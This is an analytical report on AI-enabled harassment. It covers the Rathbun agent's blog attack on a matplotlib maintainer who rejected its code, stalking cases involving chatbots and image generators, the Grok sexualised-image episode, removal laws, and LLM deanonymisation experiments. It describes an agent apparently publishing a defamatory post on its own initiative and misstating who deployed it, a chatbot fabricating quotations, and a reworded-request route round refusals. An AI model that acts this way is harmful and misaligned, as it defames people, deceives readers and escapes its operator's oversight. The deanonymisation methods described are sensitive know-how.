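To keep the agent busy, the operator told it to set timed reminders for itself. These prompted it to check for mentions of its name, find new projects, copy their code, submit changes and respond to comments. The operator also told it to write a blog about its work, because reading a blog was more convenient than receiving messages. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me".

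So before the dispute began, the agent already had somewhere to publish and general permission to answer people as it liked.

### Whether anyone ordered the attack

The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it went up. Between these denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably leaving out a "not". When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator claims to have replied only "you should act more professional".

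Shambaugh asked for help analysing the agent's GitHub activity, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the data. The third instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* gives the results. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, because a person would have had to sleep. It is much weaker evidence about who started the attack, because the GitHub activity could look the same if the operator had typed a one-line order in the seventh hour.

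Shambaugh gives odds for three explanations in the last instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, written after the operator's statement.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attacked without instruction or approval | 75% | The blog already existed; the research was too fast for a person; the agent apologised and attacked nobody else |
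| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could send messages throughout and kept quiet for six days |
| A person was posing as an agent | 5% | No such attack had happened before; people often pose as agents elsewhere |

To support the last point, Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents. As evidence against it, he notes that the agent's posts had straight apostrophes and the usual marks of generated text, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, as if someone had written it in a word processor.

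Most of this evidence counts against a human impostor, but little of it helps distinguish an unsupervised agent from one acting on orders. The evidence on that question is mainly the operator's word and some comments by the agent, which said that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. In the same comments the agent claimed to have deployed itself, so Shambaugh does not put much weight on them. An operator looking for attention also seems unlikely to have expected it from a dispute over a minor code change. On the other hand, someone launched a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN within an hour or two of the story taking off on the forum Hacker News, though Shambaugh thinks that unconnected opportunists were probably responsible. The 75% is a careful judgement by the victim, who had no way to calculate it. The operator's messages and the model's replies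 would probably settle the question, but only the activity on GitHub is public.

The 75% also covers two possible histories of the personality file. The operator may have written the combative lines, and the grammatical error in "Your a scientific programming God!" looks like a human's mistake. Or the agent may have added some of the lines itself over time. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" got into the file.

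### The sceptics

Some people thought the press had accepted the story too quickly. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* said that people who saw the episode as a sign of emerging evil machines were a little too credulous. When the security writer Bruce Schneier linked to Shambaugh's account in *Malicious AI* (2026), a reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody could know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. Schneier's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article that describes the posts on Moltbook as "more puppetry than autonomy". In the article, Cobus Greyling, whose firm Kore.ai develops agent systems for businesses, says that nothing happens there "without explicit human direction".

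If the operator's description of the set-up is even roughly true, Greyling's claim is too strong to apply to Rathbun. Standing permission to reply to anyone about anything is human direction, but not explicit direction to attack a particular person. Feenberg's objection is harder to answer, and Shambaugh allows for it in his odds.

Shambaugh had written that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece if someone asked for it through their websites. A reader of his blog replied that someone could get much the same text by asking for an emotional response to discrimination instead of a smear. If so, a model's refusals are a weak barrier even where they work as intended.

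Shambaugh argues that the degree of autonomy hardly matters to victims, because either way personalised defamation has become cheap. That is mostly right, but it does affect how many attacks to expect. If Rathbun's operator ordered the attack, a trivial annoyance was motive enough once an attack cost a single sentence. If nobody ordered it, no person had a motive at all. The number of unordered attacks would depend on how agents are set up and how often people frustrate them:

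attacks = agents running × refusals per agent × chance that a refusal leads to an attack

As an illustration, if 100,000 agents each met ten refusals a month, and one refusal in 100,000 led to an attack, there would be ten attacks a month that nobody wanted. Stopping agents from publishing without approval would prevent these attacks, but making attacks more laborious for people would not.

### Which costs the agent removed

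The table goes through the six parts of an attacker's cost, taking the operator's account as true.

| Part of the cost | What supplied it in this case | Human work needed for another victim |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Shambaugh's refusal | None |
| Research | The agent's searches of GitHub and the web | None |
| Writing | The agent | None |
| Accounts | The operator, in advance | None, until GitHub closes the account |
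| Reaching an audience | A link on GitHub, then the controversy | Unclear, as the novelty will wear off |
| Expected punishment | Low, because the operator was anonymous | None, but the risk may grow with each attack |

The agent most clearly saved human effort in research and writing. Its log includes commands that fetched Shambaugh's GitHub profile and listed the issues and pull requests he had opened in matplotlib. The agent found at least seven accepted performance improvements among them and used these to accuse him of hypocrisy. A person could have done the same work in an evening, but few people would spend an evening on a closed pull request. The agent got some details wrong, but such errors would matter little to someone who only wanted to do damage.

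The effort saved in finding a target matters less, because anyone in a quarrel already has one. But the agent's timed reminders kept sending it to new projects, where it was bound to meet more maintainers who might reject its contributions.

The agent does not seem to have obtained any accounts itself. The operator had set it up with its own accounts, and one GitHub account was enough because the attack was a single article under one name. A pile-on would have needed many more accounts, and this case provides no evidence that an agent can get them easily.

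The agent did little to find an audience, and its link reached only Shambaugh and whoever was following one pull request. The large audience came later, when Shambaugh told the story, Hacker News users discussed it and news outlets covered it, including The Register in *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026). People were interested because software had apparently attacked a person who rejected its code. The hundredth attack of this kind will not be news, so its victim may be more likely to be left alone.

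But an attack can do harm without many readers. Shambaugh worried that a future employer might ask a chatbot to review his job application, and that the chatbot would find the post and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. For that to happen, the post only has to stay online where a search can find it. Nobody has shown that this has happened to Shambaugh. When he asked various chatbots about his situation, their safety filters often ended the conversation. Readers suggested this was because other people had covered the agent's GitHub pages with a piece of text that makes Claude refuse to continue.

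### The effect on Shambaugh

The attack did not achieve its apparent purpose. Matplotlib never merged the code, and the maintainers later decided that the speed-up depended too much on the particular machine to be worth merging, whoever submitted it.

The agent's post persuaded some readers. In the second instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online took the agent's side. This generally happened where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less where people had read his account or the full GitHub discussion.

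Shambaugh's figure of a quarter is an impression, and he does not describe any count. Commenters are also a small and opinionated share of readers. Some may have agreed with the agent that projects should accept good code from any source, without believing what it wrote about Shambaugh's character. One commenter on his blog argued that he could have avoided the trouble by rejecting the code on its merits. Others may not have been people, since at least one commenter on the same blog identified itself as an OpenClaw agent.

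Shambaugh then had a second false account to correct, this time from Ars Technica, a technology site that many people trust. Its article on the incident contained quotations that he had never written or said. His blog blocks AI programs, and he guessed that a reporter had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made some up when it could not open the page. Ars Technica admitted that AI had generated the quotations and withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. In the retraction notice, the site said only that the story "did not meet our standards". Some readers took this to mean that the incident itself was in doubt, so Shambaugh asked the site to state the actual reason.

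The reply took Shambaugh more work than the attack had taken anyone, as Brandolini's law would suggest. He spent hours drafting it that same day. He was unusually well prepared to respond. He knew how OpenClaw agents worked, so he realised that an angry 1,100-word attack did not mean that an obsessive person might come to his house. He had experimented with coding agents himself, had removed his personal information from data brokers, which collect and sell it, and had frozen his credit reports. He thought his reply had held off the damage for now, but he doubted that "the next thousand people" would be as prepared.

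A less prepared victim would probably have fared worse, having no expertise to rebut the post. It is hard to say how much worse, because they would also have been less likely to draw wide attention to it.

### Who is responsible for an agent's attack

When an attack no longer takes effort, the prospect of being held accountable afterwards can still discourage it. Shambaugh saw accountability work with Ars Technica, which had a name and reputation to protect. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, and it apologised within days. None of this pressure worked on Rathbun's operator, whom nobody could identify.

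A court cannot order software to pay damages, so a victim has to sue a person or a company, most obviously the operator. The agent disputed this in a GitHub comment, wrongly claiming that an operator can do little to correct an agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". An operator can also stop the agent from publishing posts the operator hasn't read, or switch it off. Rathbun's operator did neither for six days after the attack.

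Even so, a defamation claim against the operator might be difficult. In the United States, a victim must generally prove a false statement of fact. Calling someone insecure is more likely to count as opinion, so a claim would have to rely on the details the agent invented. The victim must also show that the publisher was at fault. A private person must usually prove at least negligence, and letting an agent publish articles about people without reading them looks negligent. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. An operator who never read the post could say they had no view on whether it was true, so this rule would give people a reason not to supervise their agents.

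The court cases so far about false statements by AI systems concern the large companies that provide them. In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google because its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely connected two publishers with scams and subscription traps (Techdirt, July 2026). The court held Google directly responsible because the summaries were its own content and not merely a list of other people's pages. In the United States, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over allegedly defamatory statements by its AI tools. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses what he calls Starbuck's "sensational" theory for proving actual malice.

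The Munich court's reasoning might help someone in Shambaugh's position, since an operator who gives an agent a blog and tells it to write there arguably publishes whatever appears on it. But this extrapolates from a preliminary German ruling about a search engine, and the plaintiffs in both cases knew whom to sue.

Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. Finding out more may have been possible. GitHub presumably had records of how the account was created and used, and each company whose models the agent called would have had records of part of its activity. A US court can order companies to hand over such records to someone suing an unknown defendant, but that takes a lawyer, money and months, which is a lot to go through over one blog post. An operator who runs an open model at home leaves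 fewer records.

An anonymous human blogger can be just as hard to trace, but the difficulty matters more when an agent does the work. When an attack took an evening's work, the effort could deter people even if they were unlikely to be punished. Now that it takes minutes of computing, the risk of punishment may be the main deterrent left.

Shambaugh calls for rules on identifying AI agents, operator liability and traceable ownership, and for obligations on platforms to enforce them. The platforms' obligations are probably the most important. Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an agent because Rathbun openly described itself as one, but a malicious operator would leave that out, and no rule can be enforced on every model run on a home computer. An agent still needs an account to publish, however, and the company that provides the account can demand to know who is behind it. This would also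 expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, unless the company could check that someone was responsible without learning or revealing who.

In a November 2026 incident, the agent's operator was easy to find. Joe Thomas, who runs a countertop business in South Carolina, had given Meta's Muse agent access to its Facebook pages, and Meta locked the account because it suspected the agent was a hacker. In Raw Story's *Trump ally in court after his rogue AI's complaint campaign* (2026), Thomas says the agent then handled the dispute on its own. Within ten days it had taken the complaint to three federal agencies, three lawmakers and the White House, and filed a lawsuit for $75,000. Thomas may well have had a good case against Meta, and this was not harassment, but a person without staff would once have struggled to press a complaint in so many places so quickly. Thomas's name was on the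 claims, so if any had been false, the people concerned would have known whom to hold responsible.

### Later cases and the state of the record

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems, lists the attack on Shambaugh as *Incident 1373*. Of the six reports in the entry, four are Shambaugh's own posts, one is Ars Technica's retraction, and only The Register's article is independent news coverage. The agent's posts and GitHub activity confirm much of what Shambaugh wrote, but most of the interpretation comes from him.

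A similar case followed in March 2026. An agent called Tom had been writing Wikipedia articles until the site's volunteer editors banned it. It then complained about them in blog posts, which 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls Tom an autonomous bot and reports that it also filed a formal complaint about the conduct of human editors, but Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'* reports that a human operator directed it to write the protests. This time the operator was identified. Barrientos, in *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia*, names him as Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of Covexent.

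Like Rathbun, the agent Tom wrote publicly about the volunteers who had turned it away. Tom's posts seem to have been milder, accusing editors of "uncivil behavior". Calling them harassment would be an exaggeration, but they show that the first case was not entirely isolated.

There are also unverified reports. In a comment on Shambaugh's blog, a reader described having to delete a social media page after a stalker programmed 300 bots to send insults along with the reader's personal information. If true, this is much closer to what people fear from automated harassment than the Rathbun or Tom cases, but the comment is the only evidence for it.

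On 14 November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, the researcher J. Nathan Matias posted a request on Mastodon for examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, giving only Shambaugh's case as an example (Matias (2026)). Matias expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common, and asked whether anyone was collecting them.

Nobody yet knows how common such attacks are, and the known cases are probably not typical. Rathbun and Tom both said they were agents, and both attacked people who knew a lot about software or online disputes and could explain publicly what had happened. If an agent posed as an angry customer and attacked a shopkeeper, the shopkeeper would probably blame a customer and have no reason to report an AI incident.

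## Stalking and sexual image abuse with chatbots and image generators

Deliberate stalking is better documented than attacks by agents because some stalkers end up in court, where prosecutors have to set out what each defendant did. These cases are not typical, since police catch only some stalkers, but they let us separate what an offender did by hand from what a tool did.

### What prosecuted stalkers did by hand

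One recent case apparently involved no AI. In October 2026 a federal grand jury in Boston indicted a Massachusetts man on a charge of stalking a former political adviser. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Arrested for Cyberstalking* (2026), he allegedly called or texted her at least 40 times between 3 August and 23 September, and sent abusive messages to her parents. Forty contacts in that period is less than one a day, and each could have taken him only a few minutes. He allegedly used apps that provide free phone numbers, so blocking any one number would have achieved little.

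James Florence, an IT worker from Plymouth, Massachusetts, had spent years stalking women he knew before he could use AI. He pleaded guilty in April 2025 and received nine years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* counts more than a dozen victims and 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms.

Florence admitted to a great deal of manual work in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025). He stole victims' underwear, broke into their accounts and opened others in their names. In 2017 he posted a Craigslist advertisement for casual sex that seemed to come from one of them, a university professor. By 2011 he was already putting women's faces on other people's naked bodies, a task he later did with image generators.

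Between about September 2023 and July 2024, Florence set up at least three chatbots on two platforms that posed as the professor, and gave them the professor's personal and professional details. If a user asked where she lived, a chatbot could reply with her real address and "Why don't you come over?" One was open to the public on the site JanitorAI, according to a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database.

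The U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Faces Federal Cyberstalking Charge After Posting AI-Generated Nude Images* reports that a grand jury indicted a 21-year-old New York man in June 2026 over an alleged three-month campaign of harassment and reputation attacks against a college student in Georgia. The man allegedly falsely claimed that the student was racist, sent racist messages to student groups while posing as the student, and posted AI-generated nude images from fake accounts. He also allegedly used an online forum to direct people in the student's community to the fake material. He is presumed innocent.

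Two other men have pleaded guilty. James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. He harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025, and sent fake pornographic videos of one of them to her co-workers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Joshua Stilman, of Michigan, made sexual images of a social media influencer from her public photographs, according to the Department's *Commerce Township man pleads guilty to using AI-generated pornography*.

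| Case | Legal status | Work attributed to the defendant | Work attributed to AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts caller | Indicted | Calls, texts, messages to parents | None mentioned |
| Florence | Guilty plea | Theft, hacking, accounts, posting | Later fake nudes; conversation in the professor's name |
| Georgia student | Indicted | Fake accounts, racist messages, posting | Nude images |
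| Strahler | Guilty plea | Calls, voicemails, threats, distribution | Images and videos |
| Stilman | Guilty plea | Private messages to the victim | Nude images |

In most of these cases, the defendant used AI to make pictures and did the rest of the work without it. AI made the abuse easier, because a convincing fake video once took skills that few stalkers had. But a stalker who sends a picture to a woman's colleagues still has to find out who they are, and Strahler apparently recorded his own voicemails.

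The men who pleaded guilty were also willing to spend months or years on their victims, and the effort had never much deterred Florence. Their cases therefore provide little evidence on whether tools that save effort draw in less motivated attackers.

### How a chatbot recruits strangers

Florence's chatbots could also get other people to do the harassing. Offenders delegated harassment in this way long before language models. Matthew Herrick, a New Yorker, alleged in a lawsuit that a former partner had impersonated him on the dating app Grindr from late 2016 and sent men to his home and workplace every day. BuzzFeed News covered the case in *A Man Sent 1,000 Men Expecting Sex And Drugs To His Ex-Boyfriend*. Herrick, his friends and his lawyers submitted 100 complaints to Grindr. Reason (2019) reports that each time the company blocked a fake profile, the former partner made another.

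By this account, the former partner posed as Herrick in direct messages, so he had to hold the conversations himself. Let s be the time it takes to set up the false profile, m the time each conversation takes, and k the number of strangers who make contact.

Offender's time by hand = s + mk

Offender's time with a chatbot = s

Assuming five minutes per conversation, an offender would need about 83 hours to talk to 1,000 men. A chatbot would hold the same conversations while the offender slept. The victim's work still grows with the number of callers, because blocking one does not stop the next. Some callers may also be deceived, like the men who believed that Herrick had invited them, which makes them hard to deter with threats of punishment.

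This meets Herley's definition of a scalable attack only if we count contacts instead of victims. To target a second victim, the attacker needs another profile, with new photographs and personal details. Florence had collected much of his material through years of friendship, theft and hacking, which no chatbot could have done for him.

There is little evidence that Florence's chatbots recruited anyone. Strangers did threaten the professor by email and text, demanding sexual images, but the agreed statement attributes those messages to pictures and contact details that he had put on a shaming website by February 2023, about seven months before the first chatbot. He had already got strangers to harass her with a static post that told readers to humiliate her. She received dozens of distressing messages and calls up to August 2024, and the statement does not trace any of them to a chatbot.

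People who visit a chatbot site also usually know that they are talking to software, and may think the address is part of the fiction. The men on Grindr thought a real person wanted them to come. A chatbot that passed for a human on a dating app could hold unlimited conversations with people who believed the same thing, and would be much more dangerous than Florence's chatbots.

### The Grok images

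*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the four steps it used to take to make and distribute a sexual fake: find a capable tool, upload a picture of the target, generate the fake in private and publish it somewhere else. Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, reduced these to one. From 29 December 2025, a user could reply to a photograph of someone and tell Grok to change the person's clothes, and Grok would post the result in the same public thread.

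State propagandists who used ChatGPT to generate text had to find readers elsewhere. Grok both generated images and posted them on X, where the targets and their followers were likely to see them. X users could do this from their existing accounts.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, produced the most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok generated. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the about 4.6 million that Grok produced over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised. That is 65%, or about three million images when scaled up. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports an average of 190 a minute and says that an estimated 23,000 of the images showed children.

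With a random sample this large, the sampling error is only about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images. The definition of a sexualised image matters far more. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, and some of those people may have asked for the picture themselves. CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number of abusive ones must be lower.

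Other counts were lower but still very large. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts it reviewed, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on a single day in early January. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people presented as women.

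X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the Grok platform run by Musk's company xAI.

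Governments reacted quickly, but their investigations have been slow. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun inquiries by late January. Ofcom, the British regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In October, Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation.

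The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the case was still undecided in December, in the week that an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect. None of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce existing ones.

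### Whether the paywall restored a cost

The paywall was a rare attempt to restore a barrier that software had removed. Its effect is hard to isolate because the technical restrictions followed five days later, and nobody has published comparable measurements from before and after each change.

Fontana and colleagues measured what remained after both were in place. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected about two million public conversations with Grok and analysed the 50,041 in which it had made an image they could still retrieve. A model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised images of real people made on request. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without those cases, the share is 2.94%.

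The 3% cannot be compared with CCDH's 65% to measure a change in abuse, because CCDH counted any sexualised image, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where a user explicitly asked for one of a real person and Grok complied. Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the abuse rose or fell, but they do establish that it continued throughout the five weeks, among people with paid accounts.

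A subscription is a badly designed deterrent because X charges for the account, not for each picture. Someone who wants a single image to humiliate an acquaintance has to pay the whole fee for it, while someone who makes hundreds pays almost nothing for each. A person who already subscribed for other reasons pays nothing extra.

We would therefore expect the paywall to deter occasional abusers who had no subscription but have little effect on habitual ones. The figures fit the prediction about habitual abusers. Of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases, 170 had more than one case and accounted for 56% of the total. The nine most active accounted for a fifth. But the other 669 users appeared only once, so the fee had not stopped casual abuse either. Some of them may have made more images that the sample missed, and many probably had subscriptions already.

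Payment might also deter people by linking the account to a bank card, which makes the user easier to trace, but only if they expect someone to investigate. An audit by Lefkowitz, which Fontana and colleagues cite, concluded that the paid tier made money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

The technical restrictions had a different weakness, because a filter that looks for undressing may miss other sexualised requests. Only 42% of the confirmed cases involved a request to remove clothing or increase nudity. Other users asked for a costume, a transparent fabric or a different pose. People could also use other tools, since Marsh points out in *Sexualized images on X* that Grok is far from the only source of sexual AI images on the platform.

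About 23% of the people targeted appeared to be private individuals. This figure is rough because the model that sorted targets by public role was right only 52% of the time. Still, it fits the expectation that easier attacks will reach people whom few would have bothered to attack before.

### The Take It Down Act

Removal laws try to reduce the effort victims spend getting images taken down, without changing how much effort an attack takes. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any duplicates.

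Before this, a report often achieved nothing. Fontana and colleagues describe an audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues in which none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity came down within three weeks. X promptly removed images that the auditors reported for breach of copyright, probably because it faced legal liability for those. Twitter also refused a request to take down an account that impersonated one of Florence's victims. The account was still visible in February 2025, five months after his arrest.

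A 48-hour deadline should therefore help a good deal where platforms obey it. But the victim still has to find each image, report it and check that it has gone. Florence put the professor's name, pictures or other details on at least 15 websites, so even if all of them had complied, she would have had to deal with each separately. The duty to remove duplicates saves a victim from reporting the same picture repeatedly on one platform, but an image generator can produce a new one in seconds. If a platform uses its full 48 hours, an abuser who posts a new picture every two days can always have one online.

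The law's criminal provisions came into force first. Prosecutors believe that Strahler, who pleaded guilty in April 2026, was the first person convicted under them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty, and by June the Justice Department was urging victims to report platforms that ignored their requests. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online groups that make these images, warns that relying on one central agency risks selective enforcement. Members of the forums it examined already knew that the law covers platforms and people who share the images, but not people who teach the techniques or request a fake.

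Some evidence suggests that the prospect of the law deterred few people. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes, a major site for deepfake pornography, closed a week later. To study the effects, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They used each forum's other pornographic sections to estimate how much fake material its users would have posted without these events.

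Actual activity stayed at or above the prediction on all three forums and grew over time. On one of them the rise began before the House vote, so neither the vote nor the closure can explain all of it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cannot tell which of the two events had the larger effect. Their data end about eight months before the removal duty applied, so the study tests the threat of enforcement, not the 48-hour rule. The study does suggest that closing one site moves much of the activity to others, which leaves victims with more sites to search.

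### Evidence for the police and help for victims

AI tools can also make an offender easier to catch. In May 2026 OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man whose messages to ChatGPT, over roughly two months, allegedly described plans to kidnap and kill his former girlfriend. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that county sheriff's detectives compared the chat records with anonymous messages she had received and kept, and said the details matched him. He pleaded guilty in August to charges including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. The judge withheld adjudication, so the court did not formally convict him, and imposed eight years of probation.

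Writing the plans in a notebook would not have alerted anyone, so for someone who confides in a commercial chatbot, the expected punishment can rise even as the work gets easier. How much this deters people depends on whether they know about it and whether the company notices. The man's alleged plans were explicit and violent, and a request for a cruel but non-violent message would be much less likely to lead to a call to the FBI.

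In another case, prosecutors allege that a commercial chatbot, ChatGPT, encouraged a man accused of stalking and threatening several women, according to Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says*. If an offender runs a model on his own computer, police may still find evidence on the machine, as they did on Florence's phone and hard drives, but they need a suspect first.

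Victims could use automation too. MIDAS's *Protecting People Online*, from the University of Michigan's institute for data science and AI, describes a project that began with a small grant in 2025. Sarita Schoenebeck, Qiwei Li and Eric Gilbert are building agents to search the web for a victim's intimate images, report them and watch for new copies. They have not yet published results. Li has also built a prototype app that adds a step to discourage misuse. To see a photograph, the recipient has to hold a hand in a set gesture above the phone, which makes it nearly impossible to take a screenshot at the same time.

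If the agents work, they would do much of the work that the 48-hour rule leaves to the victim, and reporting the fifteenth website would take her no longer than reporting the first. They would have more trouble with closed groups, such as the private Discord server in an example from MIDAS. Platforms would also have to accept automated reports and tell genuine ones from malicious ones. The Chinese operators who targeted Hui Bo claimed to have filed thousands of false complaints. An agent that can find every picture of a person on the web would be just as useful to a stalker, so whoever runs it would have to check that the person asking is the one in the pictures.

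## Experiments on the cost of researching and attacking one person

Court records show what a stalker did, but seldom how long each step took or how much of it software could have done. Experiments have measured some of these steps directly. Most cover finding and researching a target, and a few test whether models will write or spread abuse when asked.

### From anonymous posts to a name

Many people post under invented names, so a harasser angered by a post may not know who wrote it. Deanonymisation, or working out the real name, used to need either well-organised data, such as lists of film ratings, or hours of a skilled investigator's time. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do it from ordinary posts.

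Researchers first selected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the correct identities were known. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. An agent then searched the web for the person described. It named the right person 226 times and the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

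The agent did less well on Reddit, where it named 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had discussed their careers. Many of the career posts were general talk about software engineering that could have come from thousands of people. The agent also seems to have identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. These scientists were the only really anonymous people in the study, so the researchers had to judge for themselves whether the matches were right.

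To test larger numbers of profiles, Lermen and colleagues built a second system that compares two fixed collections of them. A model first reduces each person's posts to identifying details, such as a city, profession or unusual hobby. The system turns these summaries into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. It uses the embeddings to shortlist the most similar candidates. Other models then compare these candidates in detail and choose one or none. Finally, the system gives each match a confidence score, so an attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

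In one test, a system started with a known person's LinkedIn profile and searched for their account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, as a stalker might. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the matches were right, it found the accounts of 45.1% of the 987 people tested. Embeddings alone found 4.4%, so most of the success came from having models compare the candidates. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

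Models also reduce the skill that the older method requires. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an agent repeated the Netflix attack, which specialists had designed by hand. The agent received a few of a person's film ratings, with some errors added deliberately, and had to find that person's record in a pool of 1,000.

People who post more are much easier to identify. When Lermen and colleagues divided Reddit users' film comments into two sets and tried to match them, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. They conclude that pseudonymous accounts have lost their "practical obscurity", the protection that the Supreme Court saw in scattered paper records. This conclusion is probably too strong for people who post little or take care. Most people in the Hacker News tests had publicly linked their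 accounts to their real names, and the researchers accept that such people may be easier to find than someone who is hiding.

### Precision, recall and the wrong people

In the first Hacker News experiment, the agent was looking for 338 people. It produced 251 names, of which 226 were right. Its precision, the share of its names that were right, was 226/251, or 90%. Its recall, the share of findable people it found, was 226/338, or 67%.

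Everyone in that experiment could in principle be found. An attacker who searches a whole forum will also come across many people who have no matching profile anywhere, and any name the search produces for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a true match. T, the recall, is the share of those accounts that the search matches correctly, and M is the share that it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of accounts without a true match for which the search still names somebody.

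Suppose an attacker searches a million accounts, of which 10,000 have a match, with invented rates of 50% for T and 1% for both M and F. The search names 5,000 people correctly. It names the wrong person for 100 of the other matchable accounts and for 9,900 of the 990,000 accounts that have no match. Precision is therefore one in three, and 10,000 people are blamed for posts they did not write.

An attacker can avoid most of these errors by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. In a million accounts, it would identify about nine people correctly and one incorrectly.

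A blackmailer has a reason to be this careful about identifying the right person, because threatening the wrong one earns nothing. But someone who wants to punish an anonymous critic may publish the first plausible name they find. The person misidentified then has to prove that they never wrote the critic's posts.

### Newer models and phone locations

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested models released up to the summer of 2026. They generated 822 interviews, each based on facts about a real person who had revealed their identity on Reddit, and told nine models in 15 configurations to identify the interviewee. The five best configurations named the right person 47% to 48% of the time and took 41 to 258 seconds on average. Two of the five used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

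The models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. For the six strongest configurations, between 18% and 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with between 89% and 97% of the names marked as high-confidence. An attacker can therefore discard most of the wrong names with almost no effort.

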